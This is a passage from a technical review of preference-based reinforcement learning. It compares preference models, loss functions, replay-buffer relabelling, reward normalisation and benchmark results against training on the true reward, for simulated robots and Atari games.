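where V is the return that the best policy would collect from that state onwards. Suppose an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of winning. The first has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Putting regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of summed reward gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance.

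To test both models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van had to reach a destination worth $50 and avoid sheep that cost $50, and the road surface, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. They calculated how well each model predicted these comparisons from the game's true rewards:

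| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is exp(−loss). Regret predicted people's preferences better than the usual model, summed reward, but neither predicted them well. Preferences also depended on the start and end positions even when the difference in summed reward stayed the same, which the usual model can't explain.

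The regret model had a clearer advantage with few labels. When Knox and colleagues divided the comparisons into sets of about 18 to 90, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model still usually had slightly higher returns. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

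Regret is hard to use for the walker because the program has to compute the best possible return from each state under every reward function it tests. Knox and colleagues approximated this on a small grid using policies prepared in advance. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for a robot with many joints. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the calculation by fitting a policy directly to the comparisons, but this leaves no reward model to reuse.

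If people do judge by regret, it is surprising that the usual method works as well as it does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. When the program fits summed rewards to regret-based labels, its outputs approximate the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still choose the best actions. It may even learn faster, because each reward shows immediately whether the action was good.

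This is exact only if the best action in every state gets a value of 0, and a fitted network will miss that slightly. The errors can do harm if the agent can return to a state it has already visited. If the values along a loop back to that state add up to more than zero, the agent may gain by repeating the loop forever. The advantage also depends on what the best policy would do next, so this kind of reward model may be wrong for a robot with a different body, even if the task is the same.

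Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a similar delivery game. Showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip moved their answers towards that measure, but this requires knowing the true reward. Teaching people to estimate one of the measures also worked, with ten participants in each group, but only the regret training led to better reward functions. When participants applied their training to a new game, the summed reward training still had an effect but the regret training did not, possibly because it tired them. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant in some settings.

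For a robot task, the labelling instructions should at least specify whether to judge only what happens in the clip or also the robot's position at the end. If the program assumes summed reward, a clip that ends mid-fall is a poor choice, and extending it by half a second would include the whole fall. Scripted teachers can't reveal this problem, because they usually calculate their labels from summed reward.

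### Avoiding overfitting

A large network can memorise a few thousand labels without learning what makes a clip good, even with the right formula. The training loop makes this more likely because it reuses old labels many times. In the first round of the full run by Ibarz's group, for example, the program drew each of about 550 labels roughly 180 times.

Christiano and colleagues took several precautions:

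- **An ensemble.** They fitted each network in their ensemble on its own random sample of the labels. The sample was as large as the full set, but the program drew it with replacement, so some labels appeared more than once and others not at all.
- **Held-out labels.** For each network, they set aside a fraction 1/e of the labels, or about 37 per cent, to measure how well it predicted answers it had not trained on. This is also the share that sampling with replacement leaves out on average.
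- **An adjustable penalty.** They added a penalty on large network weights and adjusted it to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.
- **Dropout.** On some tasks they also switched off random parts of the network during training, so that it could not rely too much on any one of them.

For example, if the training loss is 0.40, the held-out loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A held-out loss of 0.80 means the network is memorising, so the program increases the penalty. If the held-out loss is 0.41, this suggests that the penalty is too strong, and the program reduces it. Adjusting the penalty also limits the growth in scale that error-free labels would otherwise cause.

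Christiano and colleagues put each network's rewards on a common scale before averaging the ensemble, because the labels don't determine the scale or offset of the rewards. Without this step, a network whose rewards were ten times as large as the others' would dominate the average.

A model that always gives each clip in a comparison a 50 per cent chance of winning has a loss of 0.69. A held-out loss above this means the model's predictions are worse than guessing, usually because it is very confident about some wrong answers. This can happen even if it picks the right winner in most pairs, so it helps to track accuracy as well.

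The held-out labels also have to compare clips that the network hasn't trained on. When the program builds pairs from rankings or ratings, the same clip appears in many of them. In one dataset, about 9,900 pairs per person came from ratings of 159 clips. If the program holds out random pairs, the network will have trained on nearly every clip in them, and the held-out loss will be misleadingly low. Holding out whole clips, with all their pairs, avoids this.

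In an online loop, a random held-out set includes many labels for early behaviour that the agent no longer shows. A simple additional check is to measure the loss on each new batch of labels before training on it. If that loss rises while the ordinary held-out loss stays low, the reward model is not keeping up with changes in the agent's behaviour.

### Using the strength of a preference

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds this information without requiring exact scores, using signs of preference strength such as how quickly a person answered or how many labellers agreed. A quick answer often means a clear preference, but some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers.

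For each group, the program sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial last item with a fixed value of 0. It then applies the Plackett–Luce formula to the predicted differences in reward. Suppose a person answered one comparison in one second and another in three, and the reward model predicts differences of 2 and 1 in favour of the labelled winners. The values are 2, 1 and 0, so the probability of the ranking is 0.49, as for the three clips earlier. The item at 0 trains the model to predict the right winner, because a negative difference would put a comparison below it. When a group has one comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss, so labels with and without a measure of strength can go into the same dataset.

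In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the usual method with 61 to 83 per cent of the labels. But real response times didn't help on a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, perhaps because labellers also had to explain their choices. Using agreement among four labellers instead raised the score on a separate test by three percentage points, but it requires four labels for each pair. People's own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear brought no significant gain.

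The evidence for control tasks is weak. Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on three simulated robots and a driving task, with 5,000 comparisons and five runs per setting. The reward models were generally more accurate and the agents generally did better, but the differences were often within the margin of error. They also measured strength from the true returns, which are much more informative than a person's response time. Response times are worth saving because the labelling page can record them with no extra effort, but it makes sense to check whether people answer faster when the difference is obvious before using them.

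### A loss that ignores hopeless labels

Other researchers have replaced the cross-entropy loss itself. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, start from a score between −1 and 1 for how well a reward function agrees with a person's comparisons. The original score counts agreements and disagreements, so it changes in jumps. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

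loss = 1 − average of tanh(α × (return of labelled winner − return of labelled loser)).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep the rise is. A single label can therefore add at most 2 to the loss, however badly it contradicts the model. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model to change its prediction, with α = 1. The columns use different scales, so values are comparable only within a column.

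| Predicted lead of the labelled winner | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.00 |

Cross-entropy has the largest gradient on the labels that contradict the model most. Soft-TAC gives these labels little weight, on the grounds that they are probably mistakes or depend on something the model can't represent. Christiano's allowance for random answers has a similar effect, but only when the contradiction is stronger.

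Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the labels have no errors and the model can fit them all, the functions that minimise their loss are exactly those that order every pair as the labeller did. They also prove that errors don't change the best solution as long as each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong. Both results hold only as α grows without limit, when the smooth curve becomes a count again.

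In experiments with human labels, Soft-TAC's gains over plain cross-entropy were mostly too small to be certain. On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, agents landed on the pad in 70 per cent of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. The other two tasks used the human ratings from Kharyal's study, converted into pairs. On Reacher, the average return was −23 with Soft-TAC and −31 with cross-entropy, a difference that was close to significant. On the hopping robot, the two were about equal, at 1,011 and 991. With different training settings, R4 had reached −28 on Reacher and 1,410 on the hopping robot from the same people's ratings, so neither Soft-TAC nor R4 was better on both tasks.

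Soft-TAC's clearest gain over cross-entropy came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons that favoured the faster lap to learn only the reward's weight on progress along the track. The other weights were fixed, so the size of this one mattered. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, because the pairs it ranked wrongly pushed the weight down, offsetting the pairs it ranked correctly. Soft-TAC ignored most of the wrongly ranked pairs and gave a weight of 7.0. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy.

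All these experiments trained the reward model on a fixed set of labels. In an online loop, ignoring surprising labels could be harmful, because when the agent has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the labels that correct the error strongly contradict the model's predictions. Cross-entropy makes its largest updates on these labels, while Soft-TAC barely updates the model. For online training, cross-entropy with a small allowance for random answers is the safer starting point, but even this allowance weakens the correction if the error is large enough. A smaller α, or a limit on the size of the predicted rewards, would let more of these labels correct the model.

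## Keeping the agent's learning stable while its reward changes

Refitting the reward model corrects its mistakes but also changes what the agent has to maximise, so some of what the agent learned from the old rewards is then wrong.

### Why a refit disturbs the agent

Most of the algorithms in use learn a *value function*, Q(s, a). It estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards

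r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. Because each estimate builds on the next one, an error in the rewards accumulates.

Suppose a walking agent can shuffle or stride and keeps to whichever gait it starts with. The reward model gives 0.8 per step for shuffling and 0.5 for striding. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of r per step adds up to r / (1 − 0.99) = 100r, so shuffling has a value of 80 and striding a value of 50, and the agent shuffles. The labeller then marks the shuffling clips as worse, and the refitted model gives shuffling only 0.1 per step. The value of shuffling should now be 10.

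If the agent keeps learning from stored shuffling steps with their old rewards, each reward is 0.7 too high and the value of shuffling stays 70 too high. The agent then goes on shuffling, although the reward model now scores the stride higher. If half of those steps carry the new reward, the error falls to 35 and the stride wins by 5 points instead of 40.

Correcting the stored rewards doesn't correct the values immediately. The first update lowers the value of shuffling only from 80 to 0.1 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.3, because the estimate for the next state is still too high. Each pass over the data removes 1 per cent of the remaining error, so the agent needs 56 passes before it prefers the stride.

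### On-policy and off-policy learning

*On-policy* algorithms learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard that data. Christiano and colleagues used two of them, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games, because they wanted methods that cope well with a changing reward. The latest reward model scores every new batch, so old rewards can't build up. The agent's value estimates still lag after a refit of the reward model, but the agent corrects them using only up-to-date rewards. However, the agent needs a lot of practice because it soon discards the data from each step.

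*Off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep Q-networks (DQN), keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. The DQN agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained drew a batch of 32 stored steps for every four new ones, so they used each step about eight times on average. This reuse means the agent needs fewer new steps, but the stored rewards become outdated each time the reward function is refitted.

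Lee and colleagues argue that an algorithm that needs more practice also needs more labels. With 1,400 comparisons, their off-policy method PEBBLE performed as well on the Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped tasks as SAC trained on the true reward. Their version of Christiano's method used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with 2,100 comparisons, it performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward. However, PEBBLE also explored before the first labels and chose pairs by a different rule, so its advantage can't be attributed to the learning algorithm alone.

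On Atari games, off-policy learning had no consistent advantage. Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores without demonstrations with those of Christiano's group:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Some of these gaps have little to do with the changing reward. In Enduro, for example, A2C rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it has trouble learning the game even from the true score.

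Off-policy learning with corrected rewards is the better starting point for a robot, because practice is slow or expensive. If simulation takes little time or compute, an on-policy algorithm is simpler because it has no stored rewards to keep up to date.

### Recomputing the stored rewards

PEBBLE corrects the replay buffer by relabelling it. After the initial exploration, the program repeats these steps:

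1. Every K iterations, it shows the teacher M pairs of segments and stores the answers.
2. It trains the reward model on random batches of all the stored labels.
3. It runs the refitted model over the entire replay buffer and overwrites every stored reward.
4. The agent acts, and the program stores each new step with a reward from the same model.
5. The agent updates its value function and policy on random batches from the buffer.

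Steps 4 and 5 then repeat until the next labelling session. Without step 3, a single batch could contain rewards from many versions of the model. Relabelling also makes the exploration phase more useful. The rewards for those 10,000 steps originally measured only how unfamiliar each state was, and the first relabelling replaces them with estimates of how well the agent was doing the task.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of relabelling in the Quadruped experiment in which they also tested exploration, with ten runs per version. It significantly improved the returns even without exploration. This is good evidence for relabelling, although it comes from only one robot.

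Ibarz and colleagues achieved the same result without storing rewards. Each time the agent drew a batch from the buffer, the program computed the rewards with the current model. This takes a similar amount of computation to relabelling. In one of their rounds, the agent drew about 800,000 steps, while relabelling the full buffer once would have meant scoring a million. Computing rewards on demand takes less computation if the buffer is large and refits are frequent, and relabelling takes less if the agent reuses each step many times between refits.

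Relabelling is still standard practice. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) trained a DQN agent to control traffic lights and used a language model to compare the clips. They collected feedback every 5,000 steps and relabelled the whole buffer after each update of the reward model.

Neither technique updates the value function. *Dual-Force* (2025) addresses this by giving the value function and the policy a compact description of the current reward as an extra input. When the reward changes, so does this input, and the network can treat the new reward as a different task instead of unlearning the old one. The method learns varied behaviours from a fixed dataset, so its results don't show whether this would help in a loop with human labels.

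### Keeping the rewards on a steady scale

The labels may not determine the offset and scale of the rewards, so both can change from one refit to the next even if the model ranks behaviour as before. If a refit doubles every reward, the agent has to double all its value estimates, even though the best policy is the same. A larger scale also weakens any fixed term in the agent's objective, such as SAC's bonus for random actions, so the agent may stop exploring too soon.

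Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Ibarz and colleagues did this every 100,000 steps, using the labelled clips to compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the model's outputs. The agent received

0.05 × (r − m) / s.

For example, if m is 2 and s is 4, a raw reward of 6 becomes 0.05. If the next refit doubles all the outputs, m becomes 4, s becomes 8 and the raw reward becomes 12, so the agent still receives 0.05.

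Ibarz and colleagues found the standard deviation of 0.05 by experiment and describe it as important for stability. It probably also suited the rest of their system. Their agents learned to value an expert's action above the others by a margin of 1. With rewards on this scale, behaviour that stays one standard deviation above average is worth 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. With a standard deviation of 1, it would be worth 100, and the margin would hardly matter. The right scale therefore depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. A user who already has working settings for a similar task can match the scale of that task's reward.

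The normalised reward for a given behaviour falls as the agent improves, because better clips join the labelled set and raise the mean. This is harmless if all runs have the same length, but the agent may be improving even when its predicted reward stays flat.

PEBBLE and many later methods instead limit each reward to between −1 and 1 with a tanh function at the model's output. With γ = 0.99, no sum of discounted rewards can exceed 100. The rewards can still drift within their limits, though. They may start close to zero and later bunch up near −1 and 1, so that good and very good behaviour receive almost the same reward.

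### Keeping the agent exploring

An agent that has settled on one behaviour may not discover that the reward for another has gone up. TRPO is vulnerable to this because it has no separate incentive to explore. It limits how far the policy can change in one update, which normally stops the policy from losing its randomness too quickly. But if the reward changes late in training, the policy may already have lost most of its randomness.

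Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted TRPO's *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping actions unpredictable, and left the other settings at values that work well in ordinary reinforcement learning. With rewards normalised to a standard deviation of 1, they set the bonus to 0.01 on every robot task except swimming, where they used 0.001. They did not report a test without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

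### Limiting the damage from reward errors

Even with up-to-date rewards, the value function can magnify the reward model's mistakes. The agent looks for actions with high estimated values, so it tends to find those whose values are overestimated. This happens most easily with actions it has never tried, where the networks have to extrapolate. Each overestimate then raises the estimated values of the states that lead to that action.

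Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, introduced a method called SEER to reduce these errors. Its successor, described by Bai, Zhao and colleagues in *STAR* (2025), works in much the same way:

1. **Soften the labels.** Instead of training the reward model to predict the labelled winner with certainty, the program sets the target probability to 1 − ε. The loss is then lowest when the predicted totals differ by ln((1 − ε) / ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1.
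2. **Learn a cautious value function.** The program trains a second value function using only actions that appear in the replay buffer. Suppose the agent has tried two actions in a state, with values of 4 and 5, and an untried action has an estimated value of 12. An ordinary value function may build on the 12, while the cautious one uses at most 5.
3. **Hold the policy back.** The agent still maximises the ordinary value function, but it pays a penalty if its policy moves far from the one that the cautious values suggest.

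Step 1, usually called label smoothing, is meant to stop the reward model from becoming overconfident when it has few labels, even if they are all correct. *B-Pref* used it for a different purpose, handling wrong labels, and found that it did not help.

Bai and colleagues tested STAR on three movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs per task. The label budget was 100 comparisons for three tasks, 200 for the walker, 1,000 for Quadruped and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. The next table shows average scores as a fraction of what SAC achieved with the true reward. MRN is an earlier method that adjusts the reward model to improve the value function.

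| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Robot arm | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| All six | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

STAR's average was 35 per cent higher than MRN's. Removing parts of STAR shows which ones produced the gain. The Cheetah figures are returns, and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Version | Cheetah | Opening a window | Sweeping |
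|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 714 | 65 | 81 |
| Without softened labels | 609 | 50 | 60 |
| Without the policy penalty | 580 | 41 | 51 |
| Without either | 492 | 10 | 42 |

Both parts helped on every task, and the policy penalty helped slightly more. Softening the labels is much easier to add to an existing program, since it changes only the targets in the loss. Even ε = 0.01 made a noticeable difference, but large values made results worse. Tasks with more labels did best with a smaller ε, presumably because the reward model was less likely to overfit.

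Bai and colleagues also compared the agents' value estimates on Cheetah with the returns the agents earned. The estimates exceeded the returns by 32 per cent with SURF, 25 per cent with MRN and 7 per cent with STAR. Some of the gap could be a difference in scale instead of overestimation, because the estimates came from learned rewards and the returns from the true reward.

The cautious value function avoids guesses about untried actions, but it still relies on the reward model for the actions in the buffer. If the agent has already found a useless movement that the model rewards, that movement is in the buffer and looks well supported, so only new labels can correct the reward model's error.

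*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the agent on numerical rewards and comparisons in a single loss, so it needs no separate reward model. This method, Dual-Feedback Actor, matched or exceeded SAC and trained more smoothly than methods with a reward model. However, it leaves no reward model to reuse. When the program generates comparisons from the agent's own value estimates, errors in the early estimates also carry over into the comparisons.

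### How often to refit, and whether to start again

Published intervals between refits of the reward model vary widely. Christiano's model changed continuously, Zhao's every 5,000 steps, and Ibarz's every 100,000. None of these groups tested the interval separately from the supply of labels, so there is no established best interval.

The shuffling example gives a rough idea of how long an agent needs to catch up. Ibarz's agents computed their targets from a copy of the value network that the program refreshed every 8,000 steps, or 12 times a round. If each refresh counts as one pass, a round removes about 11 per cent of a long-lasting error with one-step targets and about 30 per cent with three-step targets. Ibarz and colleagues used a mixture of the two, so their agents may have spent much of the run catching up with earlier refits, although they still learned most of the games. Small, frequent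 changes to the reward are probably easier to follow than large, rare ones, if each refit has enough new labels to be worthwhile.

At each refit, the program can continue from the reward model's old weights or train a new model on all the labels. PEBBLE and Ibarz's procedure both initialise the reward model once and then keep training it. Continuing takes little compute and changes the rewards gradually. A new model might differ from the old one wherever the labels don't determine the reward, so the agent would have more to relearn.

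The argument for starting again comes from research on agents' own networks. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then learn less from later data. Periodically resetting the last few layers of the network, while keeping the replay buffer, raised the SPR algorithm's typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that later work mostly attributes the problem to measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the benefit of resetting depends strongly on how often it is done.

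A reward model also starts with a small, unrepresentative set of labels and trains on them many times, so it could suffer in the same way, though these experiments reset only agents. A user can test for the problem without disturbing the agent by occasionally training a new reward model on the same labels and comparing it with the old one on held-out labels. If the new model is clearly better, it should replace the old one. Otherwise, it is sensible to continue from the old weights by default.

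A more drastic option is to restart the agent after each refit of the reward. In experiments with language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that restarting from the original policy was robust, while policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early exploitation. A restarted walker would have to learn to walk again because its original policy is random, whereas a language model's is already competent.

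Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, since both have to learn to interpret the same images. They also tried copying weights from the policy to the reward model. Both methods destabilised training.

### Signs of trouble

On a real task, the user has only the predicted rewards, the agent's value estimates and the clips to go by. The table lists common warning signs.

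| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour gets much worse when exploration ends and learning from labels begins | The new value function is untrained or has learned from a poor reward model | Pretrain the reward model on the exploration reward and keep the value function |
| Predicted reward rises while the clips get worse | Reward exploitation | Label clips of the new behaviour and refit |
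| Value estimates jump at every refit | The scale or offset of the rewards has changed | Normalise the rewards |
| The value function's error rises after a refit and is still high at the next one | Refits are too frequent or change too much | Refit less often, or train the agent more in between |
| The agent keeps repeating behaviour that the current model scores poorly | Stored rewards are out of date, or the values haven't caught up | Check relabelling, then train for longer |
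| Actions become almost identical and a refit changes nothing | The agent has stopped exploring | Raise the entropy bonus |

Cheng and colleagues saw the first of these signs on Walker and Quadruped with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. They point out that PEBBLE keeps the policy after exploration but resets the value function. The new value function then learns from a reward model fitted to a few unreliable labels, and its poor estimates can undo what the policy has learned. Agents with a pretrained reward model recovered faster.

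Predicted returns from before and after a refit aren't comparable, because different models produced them. To find out whether the agent has improved, the program can save some trajectories from each stage of training and score all of them with the latest model. If the newest trajectories don't score highest, the agent has got worse by that model's scores.

It also helps to compare the value estimates with the discounted rewards the agent later collects from the same states, using the current reward model for both. With SAC, the sum of rewards has to include the bonus for random actions. If the estimates are much higher, the value function is wrong, and a penalty like STAR's may help. If the two agree but the clips look bad, the agent is maximising the wrong reward, and more labels are needed.

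A high loss in the reward model is a less reliable sign. Every tie adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so if 60 per cent of the labels are ties, the average can't fall below 0.42. Ibarz and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to this minimum in some games but was more than four times as high in Enduro, though their agents played it well. The scripted teacher had picked a winner even when two clips differed by a single point. The reward model couldn't predict those choices, but it learned that crashes were bad.

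## How fast and how steadily the agent learns compared with training on the true reward

With enough correct labels, agents trained on a learned reward can match those trained on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. They often fall behind on Atari games, or when the labels are few or unreliable, and their training is usually less steady.

### What makes a comparison fair

The agent trained on labels and the one trained on the true reward should use the same learning algorithm, practise in the same environment and take the same number of steps, including any exploration before the first label. Lee and colleagues include PEBBLE's exploration phase in its learning curves. In *B-Pref*, the agents trained on the true reward get the same exploration phase as those trained on labels.

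Researchers comparing two kinds of labels have to decide what counts as one label. Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels, although a comparison uses two clips and a rating uses only one. It is therefore best to report the number of labels, the number of clips and, if people do the labelling, the time it takes.

Learning speed and final performance need separate measures. Suppose two agents each train for a million steps and end with a success rate of 100 per cent, but one jumps from 0 to 100 after 200,000 steps and the other after 800,000. Their average success rates over training are 80 and 20 per cent. Nabail and colleagues report this average. Kharyal and colleagues report the area under the learning curve, which measures the same thing on a different scale.

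The spread between runs should also be reported, because an average doesn't show how many runs failed. Suppose eight of ten walkers earn 900 and two earn nothing. The mean is 720, but the interquartile mean, which *B-Pref* uses, is 900 because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. The interquartile mean describes a typical run well, but a user who can train only once also needs to know that one run in five fails.

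Small experiments can detect large differences between two agents but can't prove that the agents are equally good. If returns have a standard deviation of 200 between runs, it takes about 63 runs of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 100 points. With five runs of each, the difference would have to be more than 350 points for the same chance of detection. Most of the experiments below had between three and ten runs.

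To compare tasks with different scales, *B-Pref* normalises the results:

normalised return = return of the agent trained on labels / return of the agent trained on the true reward.

If a walker trained on labels earns 720 and one trained on the true reward earns 960, the normalised return is 720/960, or 0.75. For games such as Pong, where the score can be negative, the formula first subtracts the lowest possible score from both results.

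### The first results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison on eight simulated robot tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to moving a four-legged robot called Ant. The true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and speeds. For each task, they trained agents on 700 human labels, on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels, and on the true reward. The results are averages of five runs, except those with human labels, which come from one run per task.

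With 700 labels, the agents performed nearly as well on average as agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, but their training tended to be less stable and to vary more between runs. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the results differed from game to game. These are the results with scripted labels, averaged over three runs:

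- **Beamrider and Pong.** The agents matched or came close to those trained on the real score, even with 3,300 labels.
- **Seaquest and Q\*bert.** They eventually got close to the same level but learned more slowly.
- **Breakout.** They never caught up. They scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels.
- **Space Invaders.** They never caught up here either, but they improved a lot and often passed the first level.
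- **Enduro.** The agents learned poorly from scripted labels, but the algorithm also had trouble learning this driving game from the real score.

An agent that learns more slowly can be hard to distinguish from one that levels off at a lower final performance. If the experiment had stopped halfway, the results on Seaquest and Q\*bert might have looked like those on Breakout. A comparison at a fixed number of steps should therefore include the learning curves, which show whether the agent was still improving.

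### Nine Atari games in numbers

Ibarz and colleagues published scores for agents trained on the learned reward and on the true reward. The agents used DQfD, a version of DQN that also learns from an expert's recorded games. They trained for 50 million steps with 6,800 scripted labels and the 1,000 automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Ratio |
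|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | 1.25 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |

For Pong, the ratio uses points above the lowest possible score, −21. The median ratio is 0.64, so in a typical game the agent scored about a third less when it learned from labels than when it learned from the true reward.

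Ibarz and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to their method, because the labels covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience while the other agent received the true reward at every step. In their view, a fair test would show the other agent its reward on only 1 per cent of the steps, and that agent would then do very badly. This is a good argument about how much an agent can learn from a little feedback. But a designer choosing between writing a reward and collecting labels needs to know the gap between the two agents when the true reward is available at every step.

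The very low score in Seaquest has little to do with wrong labels. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies and has to surface regularly. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the signal that a game was over with a small penalty. The agent could gain more by staying underwater and shooting than it lost through the penalty, so it never learned to surface. The true-reward scores seem to come from the work that introduced DQfD, whose agents may not have had this handicap.

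Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another, so the reward model can learn the size of a large reward only if the labels include clips with scores in between. In Seaquest, it failed to learn how much more the agent could score by collecting all the divers and surfacing with them than by shooting enemies.

Breakout has a different problem because the score depends heavily on whether the agent discovers that it can tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this, so neither the demonstrations nor the automatic labels encouraged it. A lucky discovery in one run can considerably change the average of three runs.

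### Later methods on simulated robots

PEBBLE provides the strongest evidence that learning from comparisons can match training on the true reward. Lee and colleagues report that it matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six robot-arm tasks they tried, in addition to its results on three movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons. Each result comes from ten runs with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

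In Bai and colleagues' tests of STAR, PEBBLE had fewer labels on most tasks and fell well short of SAC, so matching SAC depends on the number of labels as well as the method.

*B-Pref* helps to explain PEBBLE's advantage over the older on-policy approach. In its tests, both methods had the same exploration phase and the same rule for selecting pairs, and PEBBLE still did better in most cases, especially with robot arms. This makes it more likely that the advantage comes from off-policy learning with relabelled rewards. When the total number of labels was fixed, asking for more of them early or late brought no large gain over even spacing in most of the tasks.

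An agent can reach a ratio of 1.00 without mastering the task. On average, STAR matched SAC on the robot-arm tasks, but it opened the window only 65 per cent of the time, which suggests that SAC hadn't mastered all of these tasks either. Ratios should therefore appear next to the actual scores.

#### R4 on six movement tasks

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and the earlier rating method, using the same version of SAC for all five. The next table gives the average final return, with standard deviation, for R4 and the best of the other methods. The last column is R4's area under the learning curve divided by the largest area among the other methods, so a value above 1 means that R4's average return was higher over the whole of training.

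| Task | Steps | R4 | Best rival | Area relative to fastest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 1 million | 737 ± 173 | QPA, 627 ± 199 | 1.09 |
| Walker, standing | 1 million | 594 ± 224 | SURF, 293 ± 114 | 1.86 |
| Cheetah, running | 1 million | 748 ± 61 | QPA, 502 ± 113 | 1.50 |
| Quadruped, walking | 2 million | 501 ± 198 | Earlier ratings, 438 ± 339 | 1.48 |
| Quadruped, running | 2 million | 451 ± 86 | Earlier ratings, 467 ± 27 | 1.09 |
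| Humanoid, standing | 2 million | 537 ± 157 | PEBBLE, 30 ± 32 | 13.7 |

The paper's learning curves include SAC trained on the true reward, but its tables don't list that agent's final returns. The highest possible return on these tasks is 1,000, so dividing R4's return by 1,000 gives a lower limit on its share of the true-reward agent's return. R4 reached at least 75 per cent of that agent's return on Cheetah, 74 per cent on Walker's walking task, and 45 per cent on Quadruped's running task. The real gaps are smaller wherever SAC also fell short of 1,000.

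R4's lead over the other methods is less certain than the paper suggests. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks. But by their own significance threshold, their p-values for the area under the curve support this only on Humanoid, where the other methods barely learned.

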